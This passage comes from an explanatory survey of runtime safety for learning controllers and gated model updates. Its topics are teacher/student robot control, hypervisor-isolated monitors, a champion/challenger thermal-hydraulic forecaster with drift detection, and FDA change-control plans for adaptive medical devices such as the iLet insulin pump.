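where ε is less than 1. On their robot, Cao and colleagues set ε to 0.65. The teacher then stays in charge for a fixed number of steps, ten in this case, before the student takes over again. The fixed period moves the robot well away from the switching point and gives the student a run of safe examples to learn from.

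While the teacher is in control, the system also corrects the student's training data. The student learns from stored records of past states, actions and rewards. For each of the teacher's steps, the system replaces the network's action in the record with

a_teacher − Fs

If the teacher commands 5 and the fixed part contributes 2, the system stores 3 as the network's action. A student that learned this example perfectly would command 5 the next time it reached that state. The coordinator doesn't restore an earlier version of the student, so whatever made the student go wrong stays in its parameters until further training changes it.

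### Trials on a cart and a walking robot

Cao and colleagues first tested the system on a simulated cart with a pole. They trained the student under randomly varied friction, then moved it to a second simulation, with friction outside that range, as a stand-in for the real world. They compared the system with the same pre-trained controller left unchanged, and with a version that kept learning without a teacher. To show that safety didn't depend on successful learning, they tested the learning systems after only two episodes of up to 1,500 steps each, and again after three, four and five. From the starting positions they plotted, only the system with the teacher always stayed inside the envelope.

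They then used a real four-legged robot. The student had learned in simulation to walk at 0.6 metres per second, but the commanded speed on the real robot was 0.35 metres per second. The robot's speed could differ from this by up to 0.35 metres per second, so standing still and walking at twice the commanded speed were both just acceptable. Its height could differ from the target by up to 0.12 metres, and its heading by up to 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees).

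The pre-trained controller broke the safety limits on the real robot. A version that kept learning without a teacher for 20 episodes of 15 seconds each wasn't reliably safe either. The full system stayed within the limits in its first episode, when the student had barely begun to learn, and in the later episodes that Cao and colleagues plotted. In the 20th episode, after about five minutes of walking, they switched the teacher off, and a video shows the student walking safely on its own.

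The results are plotted runs and videos of one robot, which give little indication of how often the system would fail in a year of use. The learning ran on a desktop computer with a large graphics card, so the trial doesn't show that the robot's own computer could run it.

### Ice, kicks and falling weights

The same group returned to simulation for its next system. In *Runtime Learning of Quadruped Robots in Wild Environments*, Cai, Mao and colleagues (2025) had a four-legged robot cross uneven ground with trees, large rocks and loose stones. After 4,500 training episodes, the robot finished the course in 45.4 seconds and used 22.3 kilojoules. With only the teacher, its backup controller, it took 59.3 seconds and used 29.3 kilojoules.

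An earlier version of the same system, tested after 1,500 episodes, collided with an obstacle. The formal safety limits covered only forward speed and body height, so a robot could walk into a tree without violating either one.

Mao, Cai and Sha (2025), in *Real-DRL*, returned to a real robot indoors and disturbed it in ways not covered in the student's training. They dropped weights of about 1.8 kilograms on its back, kicked it, pushed it from the side and added random errors to the student's commands. In one test, a real fault also interrupted the service of the robot's computer. The robot stayed within its safety limits in all three combinations they tried.

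The new system also changes how the student learns from the teacher. Dangerous moments are rare, so a random sample of past experience contains few of them. To correct for this, the system stores the teacher's experience separately and draws more of it when the robot is near the edge of its envelope. In the paper's example, the teacher's share of each training batch equals sᵀPs, so it is about 20% when that value is 0.2 and 100% when it reaches 1.

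In a simulated course with patches of ice, Mao and colleagues compared their system with several others after 4,500 episodes.

| Controller | Waypoints reached | Result | Time | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe learning method CLF-DRL | 0 | Fell | – | – |
| Safe learning method Phy-DRL | 1 | Collided | – | – |
| Runtime assurance | 2 | Fell | – | – |
| Neural Simplex | 2 | Collided | – | – |
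| Teacher alone | 4 | Finished | 55.5 s | 26.8 kJ |
| Student and teacher | 4 | Finished | 45.3 s | 21.7 kJ |

"Runtime assurance" here means a Simplex-style system with a fixed backup. The table gives one outcome per controller, not a success rate, so the differences between the failures may be due to chance.

### Returning control to the learner

In the original Simplex design, the backup stayed in charge until a person re-enabled the other controller. This is safe, but a rover that brakes for one obstacle may never finish its journey. Phan and colleagues proposed retraining the network, then returning control to it only when another switch to the backup wasn't imminent. Cao and colleagues later returned control after a fixed number of steps.

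Phan and colleagues use two tests to decide when to return control to the network. One simulates the network's control and returns it only if the network wouldn't trigger the monitor in the next few steps. The other, which they used for the rover, requires a minimum distance from the switching boundary. The rover has to be at least 0.81 metres from every obstacle, which leaves room for five steps at full speed plus the 0.41 metres needed for a safe stop. Without the extra distance, control could pass back and forth between the two controllers every few steps.

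While the backup drives, the network keeps proposing commands, which the system tests only in simulation. A command that would take the robot out of the recoverable region receives a large penalty, −20,000 for the rover. The network trains on these penalties but never on the backup's commands, because Phan and colleagues didn't want it to imitate a cautious controller.

The backup took over in 456 of 10,000 simulated journeys and was in control for 70,974 steps. The network went through one round of retraining for each of those steps. Phan and colleagues then tested the network without its backup from 1,000 starting positions.

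| Outcome of 1,000 test runs | Before retraining | After 20,000 rounds | After 50,000 | After 71,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would have needed the backup | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 |
| Reached the target | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 |

These 71,000 rounds of retraining helped more than three million more steps of the original training, presumably because they concentrated on situations where the network had failed. But the obstacles were in the same places throughout, and the retrained network would still have needed its backup in 8 of the 1,000 runs.

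Another simulation used an insulin pump with a deliberately undertrained network. The pump can't remove insulin it has already delivered, so the backup can only switch the pump off, and it has to do so while the insulin already in the body is still harmless. The backup took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. In a separate test without the backup, the network reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 runs before retraining and in none afterwards.

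The two groups disagree about what the learner should learn from. Phan and colleagues trained networks to balance a pendulum. In one version, they replaced every unrecoverable command with the backup's command, both on the pendulum and in the training data. After a million steps, those networks still made an unrecoverable move in all 1,000 test runs, while networks trained with penalties made none. Training only on the corrected commands gives a network no information about how bad its own commands were.

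This looks like a serious objection to the student-and-teacher design, which also replaces commands in the training data. Cao and colleagues' student has some protection because it is trained beforehand and its reward drops as soon as it moves the robot outwards, before the teacher steps in. They report faster and steadier learning than without a teacher, but they didn't compare their corrections with penalties. The later comparison on ice doesn't settle the question either, because Neural Simplex also used a different backup controller.

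### Keeping the learner's software away from the monitor

A monitor is of little use if the learner's software can crash it, overwrite its memory or take up the processor when the monitor needs to run. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) separated the learner from the monitor with a hypervisor, which divides one computer into several virtual ones. The neural network runs on one virtual computer, and the monitor and backup controller run on a second, which is the only one that can operate the motors.

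The first test used a real pendulum on a motorised arm. The network had three processor cores and 2 gigabytes of memory, and the safety software had one core and 256 megabytes. The monitor switched to the backup when xᵀPx reached 1, where x is the pendulum's state, and returned control to the network when that value fell below 0.1. It also checked that the network's commands arrived on time, because a correct command can still do harm if it comes late.

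Evaluating xᵀPx took less than half a microsecond. Sending the state to the network, running the network and getting the answer back took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds. The controller needed a new command every 4 milliseconds, so the slowest case left only 0.02 milliseconds. Both networks in the study had finished training in simulation, so these timings don't include any learning. A training job on the same cores could make late answers more common, but the hypervisor would still keep the monitor's core free.

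The second test used a wheeled rover in a corridor. The safety software lowered the speed limit as the rover approached a wall and stopped the rover if it came too close. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the system triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. Nesti and colleagues also simulated an attack by doubling the network's speed commands. The safety software limited the excess speed, and the rover finished the course. After a full stop, a person had to confirm that the network could take over again.

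Isolation made the rover much harder to build. Each virtual computer needed its own network and USB ports, so the team had to divide the sensors and motors between them. The safety side needed two processor cores, and the team took several attempts to get communication between the two sides working properly. Over 99% of messages made the round trip in 10 microseconds or less.

The team's monitor checks only the pendulum's current state. In theory, it must predict the next state to guarantee stability, as Phan and colleagues do for their rover. The team had little computing time to spare and knew that their envelope was smaller than the region from which the backup could recover. They saw no failures in their tests, but they advise other designers to take the prediction into account.

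### If the floor turns to ice

The rover's braking distance of 0.20 metres from full speed holds only for a certain grip. On a slippery floor where it can brake only half as hard, it needs 0.40 metres. If the backup takes over with 0.41 metres left, the rover stops a centimetre from the wall. With a third of the normal grip, it hits the wall even though the monitor switched to the backup when it should.

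Cai and colleagues make this criticism of systems with a fixed backup. Their own teacher updates its physics model from the latest sensor data whenever it takes over. In their published equations, though, the robot's orientation is the only part of the model that changes. Ice changes the feet's grip, so the teacher still has to treat that change as an error in its model.

The proofs allow for some error of this kind. Let q be the teacher's squared distance from its target, on a scale where the region covered by the proof ends at 1. In the 2025 version, each step gives at most

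q_new = αq + c

where α is the factor by which the teacher shrinks q, and c depends on the largest error in the physics model. If α = 0.8 and c = 0.1, q settles at 0.5 or below. If c = 0.25, the bound is 1.25, and the proof no longer keeps the robot inside the region. Control can return to the student only if q settles lower still.

The 2024 proof has a weaker basis. It assumes a limit on how much the model's error can differ between states, and its conclusion is that the distance to the target shrinks to zero. That can't hold if a steady force, such as a load on one side, keeps pushing the robot away from the target. The 2025 version assumes a limit on the size of the error instead, which allows for such a force.

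Mao and colleagues accept that even this limit may fail in a snow squall or a natural disaster. Their teacher therefore compares the robot's actual state with its model's prediction and, if the difference is too large, adds a command meant to cancel the difference. (The printed formula gives the command the same sign as the difference, which would double the difference under their own equations, so the sign is presumably a misprint.) The correction uses the previous step's error, so a foot that suddenly meets ice will slip before the teacher can respond. Mao and colleagues don't prove that the robot stays safe with the extra command, or that its motors can deliver it.

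The teacher's solver also has to find a feedback rule wherever the teacher might take over. The proofs show that the robot is safe if the solver finds one, but not that one always exists. Cao and colleagues run the solver in parallel with the student so a recent rule is ready when the coordinator switches to the teacher. Mao and colleagues found that one common solver gave unstable and inconsistent results on different computers, and replaced it. They also wrote a version for small devices. In tests on a desktop computer, it cut memory use from 485 to 10 megabytes and running time from 49 to 14 milliseconds.

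For the pendulum, Nesti and colleagues tested the backup in simulation from states sampled along the edge of the envelope, varying the physical parameters by 5%, and found no failures. They note that sampling can't give an absolute guarantee. A patch of ice can also change grip by far more than the 5% they tested.

### If the sensors are wrong

Every switching rule here treats the monitor's estimate of the robot's state as exact. In one dimension, a switch at sᵀPs = 0.65 happens 81% of the way to the boundary. If the state estimate can be wrong by 20% of that distance, the robot may already be outside when the coordinator acts. The same margin must also cover computing and motor delays. A designer can switch earlier to allow for sensor error, but this leaves the student less room to learn.

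Phan and colleagues state the assumption and write that a controller can often reconstruct missing information from past states and actions, but that this process is prone to error. Nesti and colleagues reduced the risk on their rover by using the camera only for the network and giving the monitor only laser distance measurements, which are more reliable than distances estimated from camera pictures.

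Zheng and colleagues want perception software to report how uncertain it is, and to output "unknown" when conditions fall outside those it was built for. A monitor could respond to such a report by switching to the backup controller. That would help the braking rover, which can start to brake without knowing exactly where the wall is. It would help a walking robot less, because its teacher calculates every command from the state estimate that is now in doubt.

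## A thermal-hydraulic forecaster that is updated only after passing tests

Instead of supervising a learning model while it runs, as Simplex does, engineers can keep an updated model out of use until it has passed a test. Lim, Lee and Bang (2026), in *Validation-Gated Multi-Agent Governance for Online Adaptation of Thermal—Hydraulic Surrogate Models*, tried this with a model that forecasts conditions in a laboratory cooling loop. (A surrogate is a fast model that stands in for a slow physics simulation. This is a different group from the Lim and colleagues who designed the selective resets for image classifiers.)

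### Ten seconds ahead in a cooling loop

The loop is a scaled-down copy of a pressurised-water reactor's cooling system, with heaters instead of nuclear fuel. The model uses the last 60 seconds of readings from 105 channels to predict 77 quantities, such as temperatures, pressures and flow rates, for each of the next ten seconds. The measured values arrive within those ten seconds, so the system does not need to estimate its errors without labels.

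Lim and colleagues trained the model on 8,410 seconds of records from normal operation, power reductions and a simulated loss of electrical power. They then replayed two recordings of conditions absent from the training data. In one, a heat pipe in the upper reactor vessel removed heat by a new route. In the other, power and flow followed a new schedule. At one forecast per second, the recordings last about 45 and 53 minutes.

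The test setup differed from a deployed edge device. The forecaster ran on recordings from real equipment, and its initial training used an Nvidia RTX 3090, a large desktop graphics card. Some versions also queried language models at every step, which would be hard on a small device without a network connection. The forecaster doesn't control anything, so a bad update could mislead an operator but couldn't directly change how the equipment runs.

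### The champion and its challengers

The model that serves predictions is called the champion. Candidate replacements, called challengers, train in the background, and one becomes champion only if it passes the tests. *PDx* (2025) describes the same arrangement in lending, where a credit-risk system compares its champion with new challengers every month on the most recent held-out data.

The battery model in the electric car changed its parameters in place, so a bad update immediately affected the next forecast. With a separate challenger model, a failed training run wastes computing time but does not affect the forecasts. However, the device needs enough memory to hold at least two models.

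A challenger can also be a different kind of network from the champion. Lim and colleagues compared seven kinds of network on the original records and chose a Fourier neural operator, which represents patterns over time as combinations of waves, as the first champion. Its challengers included transformers and graph neural networks, which model links between variables.

### Four permitted actions

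The system processes the stream in chunks and takes one of four actions after each.

| Action | Effect | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Keeps the champion unchanged | No reason to act |
| Alarm | Records a warning but changes nothing | Signs of trouble without grounds for an update |
| Fine-tune | Trains the champion a little further | Error of at least 5 for four chunks |
| Retrain | Trains challengers in the background | Error of at least 8 for two chunks, or at least 5 for eight chunks with signs of drift |

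The error is the average absolute error over all 77 quantities, each in its own unit. A value of 5 therefore has no single physical meaning, and quantities with large numerical values count for more. After an action, the system waits 4 to 12 chunks before intervening again, so that it can measure the effect.

In the simplest adaptive version, fixed rules propose the actions. Other versions get a plan from one language model, or from five language-model agents with separate roles. Of the five, one summarises the errors, another suggests a cause, and a third proposes whether to hold, fine-tune or retrain. A fourth checks the proposal for risks and can object, and the last combines their answers into a recommendation. In every version, fixed numerical tests determine whether a model is installed, and none of the agents can install one.

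Fine-tuning has its own safeguards. After training, the system moves the new weights 35% of the way back towards the old ones, so a weight that went from 1 to 2 ends up at 1.65. It rejects the update if the model's outputs have shifted too far. It then tests the model on 16 samples, some recent and some stored, and rejects the update if any prediction isn't a finite number or if more than 0.5% of predictions fall outside set limits. These last two checks would catch a model that had broken down, but not one that had only become less accurate. Lim and colleagues also count fine-tuned models among the challengers, which suggests that these models face the full gate too, but the published procedure leaves this unclear.

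### The promotion gate

A challenger runs against the champion for two chunks. To replace it, the challenger must lower the average error by at least 0.02 and do no worse on five other measures: the share of forecasts above the warning level, the root-mean-square error, the 95th percentile of the errors, the average of the largest errors, and the share of predictions outside the set limits.

The required gain is only about 0.3% of the frozen model's error, so most of the strictness comes from the other measures. For example, if the champion's errors on four forecasts are 6, 6, 6 and 6, and the challenger's are 2, 2, 2 and 14, the challenger has the lower average error, 5 instead of 6. But the gate rejects it because its root-mean-square error, which gives large errors more weight, is 7.2 instead of 6. An operator would probably agree, since an occasional large error can do more harm than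 consistent smaller ones.

### How ADWIN detects drift

The signs of drift come from ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, which Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, introduced. ADWIN keeps a window of recent errors. After each new one, it tries cutting the window into an older part with n₀ errors and a newer part with n₁, and compares their averages. It signals drift if they differ by more than

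ε = √( ln(4n/δ) / 2m )

where n = n₀ + n₁ and m = n₀n₁/n. The number δ limits the chance of a false alarm, and the errors must lie between 0 and 1, so a forecasting error has to be rescaled first. (*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) gives this bound but describes m as the harmonic mean of the two lengths, which is twice as large. Hoeffding's inequality, on which the bound rests, requires the smaller value.)

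When ADWIN finds a difference larger than ε, it drops the older part of its window. The window grows while conditions are stable and shrinks after a change, so the engineer doesn't have to choose its length in advance.

For example, suppose δ is 0.002, the window holds 200 errors with an average of 0.2, and the average error then jumps to 0.5. After 50 new errors, ε is 0.41, so the difference of 0.3 is too small to signal drift. After 119 new errors, ε has fallen just below 0.3, so ADWIN signals drift and drops the 200 old errors. If the average had risen only to 0.3, ADWIN would never have signaled drift, because the difference would be 0.1 and, with 200 old errors, ε can't fall below 0.2 however many new ones arrive.

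This insensitivity can matter in practice. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) tested ADWIN as a trigger for retraining models that detect attacks in network traffic. With 800 labels spread over a gradually changing stream, retraining triggered by ADWIN improved accuracy by 0.71 percentage points on one dataset and not at all on two others. Retraining triggered by changes in the inputs gained 9.44, 4.06 and 2.50 points. By the formula above, even with 400 labels in each part, the error rate has to change by 19 points before ADWIN reacts. The tests used the default settings, and a less cautious δ might have done better.

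ADWIN detects changes in the error, but it doesn't test whether a new model would reduce it. A failing sensor also raises the error, and retraining on its readings could make the forecasts worse. Under Lim and colleagues' rules, drift is therefore one reason to train a challenger, but the challenger is installed only if it passes the gate.

### Results in the cooling loop

The table shows the average over six runs, with three random starting points for each recording.

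| Version | Average error | Share above warning level |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 7.06 | 56.8% |
| Scheduled background retraining | 6.96 | 54.1% |
| Fixed rules | 6.54 | 46.4% |
| One agent, most decisions | 6.39 | 45.8% |
| Five agents, selected decisions | 6.34 | 45.1% |
| One agent, selected decisions | 6.24 | 43.5% |
| Five agents at every step, with scheduled retraining | 5.72 | 35.8% |

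The best adaptive version had 19% lower error than the frozen model, and the 95% confidence interval for that improvement excludes zero. The intervals for the adaptive versions overlap, so the study doesn't show that five agents do better than fixed rules. Six runs on two recordings are also weaker evidence than six independent recordings would be.

Lim and colleagues used the same gate in every adaptive version they tested. Their results therefore show that gated adaptation can beat a frozen model, but not how much the gate contributed.

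In the six runs of the best version, 13 challengers became champion: eight graph networks and five transformers. In one heat-pipe run, a transformer replaced the original champion after lowering the validation error from 8.60 to 5.64. A graph network later replaced the transformer after lowering the error from 4.74 to 3.16. Lim and colleagues don't report how many promotions later did harm, but they do report that the original model would have performed better during some stretches.

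In a smaller preliminary study on the same facility, *Agentic Continual Learning for Adaptive Forecasting in Thermal-Hydraulic Loops* (Lim and Bang, 2026), a single language model chose the action for each of 229 chunks. It chose to hold 190 times, to fine-tune 16 times and to retrain 23 times, and never chose only to raise an alarm. Only 4 of the 23 challengers passed the gate. The average error fell from 14.88 with a frozen model to 13.24. Over the three chunks after each action, retraining lowered the error by about 3 on average, while fine-tuning had mixed results. The worst error fell only from 36.58 to 34.37, partly because a sudden change raises the error before there is enough data to train a challenger.

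### When a gate is worth having

Fernández-Barrios and colleagues did compare gated and ungated updating. Their gate tests each challenger on 32 labelled records of network traffic and installs it only if it is more accurate than the current model. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy compared with never updating, for three public datasets. Accuracy here is the average of the scores on attacks and on harmless traffic.

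| Conditions and challenger's training data | Rule | CICIDS2017 | UNSW-NB15 | ToN-IoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drift, a quarter of the champion's data | Always install | −1.70 | −0.65 | −0.24 |
| No drift, a quarter of the champion's data | Gate | −0.03 | −0.19 | 0.00 |
| No drift, as much data as the champion | Always install | +0.25 | +0.07 | +0.02 |
| No drift, as much data as the champion | Gate | +0.64 | +0.06 | −0.01 |
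| Drift, as much data as the champion | Always install | +9.44 | +4.06 | +2.50 |
| Drift, as much data as the champion | Gate | +9.28 | +3.83 | +2.28 |

The gate prevented most of the harm from challengers trained on too little data. When the challengers had as much data as the champion, the gate made little difference or slightly reduced the benefit of updating. Some identical records appeared in both the training and test data. A repeat that kept them apart showed the same broad pattern, but some of the comparisons were weaker. In 13 replays of real traffic in its original order, installing every update never did worse than never updating.

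A device that retrains on its last few minutes of data resembles the cases in the first two rows. Lim and colleagues avoid much of this disadvantage by training challenger models on both the original records and the new stream.

The difficulty comes partly from having only 32 records. Suppose two models disagree on 4 of them, and the challenger is the worse model, right in only 40% of such disagreements on average. It still wins or ties 52% of the time. Rejecting ties lowers its chance of passing to 18%, but a better challenger, right in 60% of disagreements, then passes only 48% of the time. In an early version of the experiments, the gate allowed ties, and 23% of the accepted updates did harm. Challengers in that version also had to use the champion's old scaling of the data, which put them at a disadvantage.

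### Which data should decide

A challenger that has overfitted to the last ten minutes will do well on a test taken from those ten minutes. A test on old records has the opposite problem, because it may reject a model that has rightly changed along with the conditions. Suppose the gate has to choose between three models with these errors:

| Model | Recent data | Old data |
|---|---|---|
| Champion | 8 | 3 |
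| Well-adapted challenger | 5 | 4 |
| Overfitted challenger | 4 | 7 |

If recent data make up less than 25% of the test, the champion has the lowest average error. Between 25% and 75%, the well-adapted challenger has the lowest, and above 75% the overfitted one does. A rule that allowed no increase in error on old data would reject both challengers.

The right share depends on whether the old conditions will return. Errors on the earlier records matter a great deal if technicians take the heat pipe out next week, but hardly at all if it stays in the loop for good.

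Lim and colleagues test challengers on a mix of recent stream data and stored samples from the original records and the earlier stream. They don't state the proportions. The challengers also train on the original records and the accumulated stream, so the stored samples mainly show whether a challenger has kept what it learned. The two-chunk trial should use readings new to both models, but it is short.

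This overlap also affects the study's test for forgetting. On all 8,343 windows of the original data, the final champions had an average error of 1.96, compared with 2.91 for the first champion. That is good evidence against catastrophic forgetting, though some channels got worse. But because the new champions had trained on those same records, the result doesn't show that they would do better in another run under the old conditions.

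Dutta (2026), in *Train Often, Deploy Selectively*, avoids the overlap by judging challengers only on data that arrive after their training. The models predict whether cryptocurrency futures will rise, fall or stay level over the next five minutes. Each challenger runs in the background for a week while the current model continues to receive small updates. The challenger takes over only if it predicted that week better. In replays of 48 weeks of market data, 114 of 528 challengers passed this test. Prediction loss was 0.08% lower than when every challenger took over after the same week's wait, so in ordinary use the test mainly avoided unnecessary replacements.

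The gate mattered far more in a stress test with a network poorly suited to the training method. The challengers in this test did well on the validation data, which came from the same four weeks as their training data, but badly on later data. Installing them immediately gave an average loss of 12.65, and installing them all after a week gave 15.87. Assigning equal probability to the three outcomes would have given 1.10. The gate rejected 236 of 240 challengers and kept the loss at 1.0714, almost the same as the 1.0712 from small updates alone.

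Even fresh data cover only the trial period. Across 288 of Dutta's decisions, the one-week trial result agreed with the result over the following three weeks 74% of the time. A longer trial may be more reliable, but it keeps the old champion in service longer, possibly in conditions that no longer suit it.

The forecaster can also get worse through a series of small updates that each do too little harm to detect. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) calls this gradual decline "bio-creep". In its simulations, bio-creep occurred regularly under approval rules that did not control the rate of wrong approvals. If each of five promotions raises the error in some rare condition by 4%, too little for the gate to detect, the total increase is 22%. Comparing each challenger with the frozen baseline as well as the current champion would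 make the decline easier to detect, if the test data include the rare condition.

### Active and disabled rollback triggers

If a bad challenger passes the gate, the system can return to the last stable champion. In Lim and colleagues' tests, it was configured to do this if a prediction wasn't a finite number or if more than 2% of predictions fell outside the set limits. They had also designed a trigger for persistently critical errors, but disabled it in these tests.

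A new champion that predicted plausible but wrong flow rates would therefore have stayed in service until a challenger beat it, even if the previous champion was better and still in storage. Its errors could only have started another round of retraining.

The limit on out-of-range predictions could also cause a mistaken rollback. The system sets the accepted range from the original records, with some margin. If a change in the loop pushes real temperatures outside that range, correct forecasts count as out of range, and enough of them would bring back a model trained for the old conditions. Lim and colleagues list rollback among the parts of the system that still need their own tests.

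## Medical devices authorised to change after sale

Unlike Lim and colleagues, a company that sells medical devices in the United States can't freely choose the rules of its gate. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally requires a new submission before any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. For a model that improves with new data, this could mean a submission for every round of retraining. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA authorise a set of changes in advance, along with the tests each change must pass.

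According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA proposed predetermined change control plans in 2019, and Congress gave them a legal basis in 2022. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends the same three parts for a plan as the December 2024 version. The guidance isn't binding, and companies can still submit each change separately.

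### What a plan contains

The description of modifications lists each change the company intends to make and how well the changed device must perform. The modification protocol explains how the company will manage its data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, and it sets the pass marks beforehand. In the impact assessment, the company weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together, and explains how the tests reduce the risks.

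The FDA wants test data that was not used in training, generally from several sites that didn't supply any training data. This would rule out the overlap between training and test data in the cooling-loop study.

In FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar on the December 2024 version, officials explained how a company decides whether it may release an update. If the description lists the change and the company made and tested it as the protocol requires, the company documents the change and releases it. Otherwise the ordinary rules apply, and in most cases the company needs a new submission.

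One of the guidance's worked scenarios concerns patient-monitoring software. Suppose such software sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as the software still detects at least 95% of real emergencies. (The numbers here are invented.)

| Retrained version | Can the company release it under the plan? |
|---|---|
| False alarms fall from 20 a day to 12, and it detects 96% of emergencies | Yes |
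| False alarms fall to 8 a day, but it detects only 93% of emergencies | No, because it fails the test |
| It also predicts emergencies 15 minutes ahead | No, because the plan doesn't list prediction |

The prediction feature falls outside the plan even if it is accurate and useful. Doctors would use a forecast differently from an alarm, and nobody has reviewed how the company would test it.

In a clearance letter for an insulin pump, FDA (2026) says the device is legally "adulterated" and "misbranded" if the company deviates from its plan in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness and doesn't file a new submission. The plan applies only to the version of the device the FDA authorised it with, so after a significant change outside the plan, the company has to establish the plan again for the new version.

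The most common route to market, known as 510(k), requires a company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If the older device has a change plan, the company must compare its device with the version from before any changes under that plan. This prevents a company from letting a device get slightly worse through several permitted updates and then using the result as the standard for its next product.

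### A lung-disease test that changed under its plan

Fibresolve is software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how its developers retrained it under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the original device. No patient's data could be used for both training and testing. The new version also had to meet the original targets for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that the software correctly identifies) and specificity (the share of patients without the disease that it correctly rules out).

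These targets set a minimum for overall performance, however many updates follow. For subgroups of patients, the protocol instead required the new version to be no worse than the previous one, within some margin. Performance in any one subgroup could therefore still decline gradually over successive updates, which is the bio-creep described with the cooling loop.

Fibresolve is a locked device, meaning its model stays fixed between updates. The developers retrain the model and check the result before anyone uses it, much as happens with the challengers in the cooling loop.

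### Automatic changes and changes to one device

The guidance also covers changes that software makes by itself, which the FDA calls automatic or "continuous learning". A change is manual if a person has to act, review or decide at some point. Regulators distinguish global changes, which go to every copy of a device, from local ones, which differ between hospitals or patients.

Fibresolve was retrained manually, and one set of tests could cover every copy of the new version. When a pump adjusts itself to its wearer, each wearer ends up with a slightly different device. Data from other people can't show whether one wearer's settings are right, and no one reviews the new settings before the pump uses them. A company can only test the learning procedure on many people and limit what the procedure can do.

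A plan for automatic changes would therefore need a gate that runs on the device. The review *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* states that the August 2025 guidance is not "blanket permission for autonomous learning".

### How many devices have a plan

In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, a research letter in *JAMA Health Forum*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) searched FDA databases and found 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. Of these, 43 (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan. The FDA authorised the first device with a plan in the third quarter of 2023 (Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*).

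The public documents included a list of modifications for about 90% of the plans, a protocol for 83%, a way of notifying users for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%. Of the plans with a notification method, 70% used changes to the labelling or instructions, and only 30% used direct contact. A hospital could miss an update unless someone reads the new instructions.

These shares measure what companies and the FDA published. A company may have given the FDA a full impact assessment that doesn't appear in the public summary. Many of the 794 devices reached the market before the FDA finished its guidance in December 2024, so the count may understate current interest. The count doesn't show how often companies have used their plans or how many plans allow a device to learn by itself.

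*Predetermined Change Control Plans*, a paper on principles for such plans, notes that the FDA recommends a public summary of the planned changes, the test methods, the required performance and how users will be told about updates. If the summary omits the required performance, outside researchers can't tell how hard it is for an update to pass the tests.

### An insulin pump that adapts to its wearer

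The iLet, a wearable insulin pump from Beta Bionics, learns by itself. People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they need a slow background supply, larger doses at meals, and corrections when glucose rises too far. Too little insulin leads to high glucose and eventually diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids. Too much can make a person lose consciousness.

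Most automated insulin pumps start from settings that a doctor and patient work out, such as how much insulin to give per gram of carbohydrate. The iLet needs only the wearer's weight to start. According to the company's summary, which FDA (2023) published with the clearance, it then adapts three controllers, for background insulin, corrections and meals. A glucose sensor under the skin sends a reading every five minutes. At meals, the wearer enters breakfast, lunch or dinner and whether the meal has the usual amount of carbohydrate, more than usual or less than usual.

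Like the electric car, the pump can measure the result of each decision. If glucose stays high for hours after breakfast, the breakfast dose was probably too small. But stress, exercise or a bent tube can also change the reading, and the pump doesn't measure any of these directly.

Every dose the pump gives also changes the readings it learns from. If it gives too much insulin and the wearer drinks juice to recover, the sensor records the resulting rise in glucose. A learning rule that did not account for the cause of the rise could treat it as a sign that the wearer needs more insulin.

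Fixed limits apply regardless of what the pump has learned. The table compares these limits with those of Control-IQ, the existing system to which the FDA found the iLet substantially equivalent.

| Setting | iLet | Control-IQ |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum background rate | 11.5 units per hour | 15 units per hour |
| Maximum single dose | 24 units for a meal, 30 overall | 25 units |
| Maximum automatic correction | 3 units from a sensor reading, 6 from a finger-prick reading when the sensor is offline | 6 units |
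| Glucose target (mg/dL) | 110, 120 or 130 | 110 with automation on |

These limits are wide because one product has to suit both a small child and a large adult. The maximum background rate would deliver 276 units of insulin a day, several times what most people with type 1 diabetes use. Such a limit can stop a gross error, but not a dose that is within the limit and still wrong for the person receiving it.

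### A holiday that changes the breakfast dose

A made-up learning rule shows what can happen within the limits. Suppose the pump stores a dose D for a usual breakfast. After each breakfast it works out the dose N that would have been right and moves a fifth of the way towards it:

D ← D + 0.2(N − D)

At home, the wearer needs 6 units for breakfast. During a week at a hotel, the wearer eats breakfasts that need 10 units but keeps announcing them as usual. By the end of the week, the pump's breakfast dose, D, has risen to 9.2 units. At the first breakfast back home, the pump therefore gives 3.2 units too many, although the dose is far below the 24-unit limit. At this learning rate, the pump needs nine breakfasts to get back within half a unit of the right dose.

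The pump can reduce or suspend background insulin when glucose falls, but like the simulated pump with a backup controller, it can't remove insulin it has already delivered. Announcing the hotel breakfasts as "more" would presumably have helped, since the pump would not have treated them as usual breakfasts.

A personal limit would catch more errors. If D could move no more than 25% from a value a doctor had checked, it would stop at 7.5 units. The same limit would also restrict the pump when a growing child really needed more insulin, so the doctor would have to review the limit from time to time. The company's summary mentions no limit of this kind.

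### If the sensor stops working

When sensor readings stop, the iLet switches to a temporary mode that sets background insulin from the wearer's past requirements. The wearer can still announce meals and enter finger-prick readings, which the pump uses like sensor readings. The company advises using this mode for as short a time as possible.

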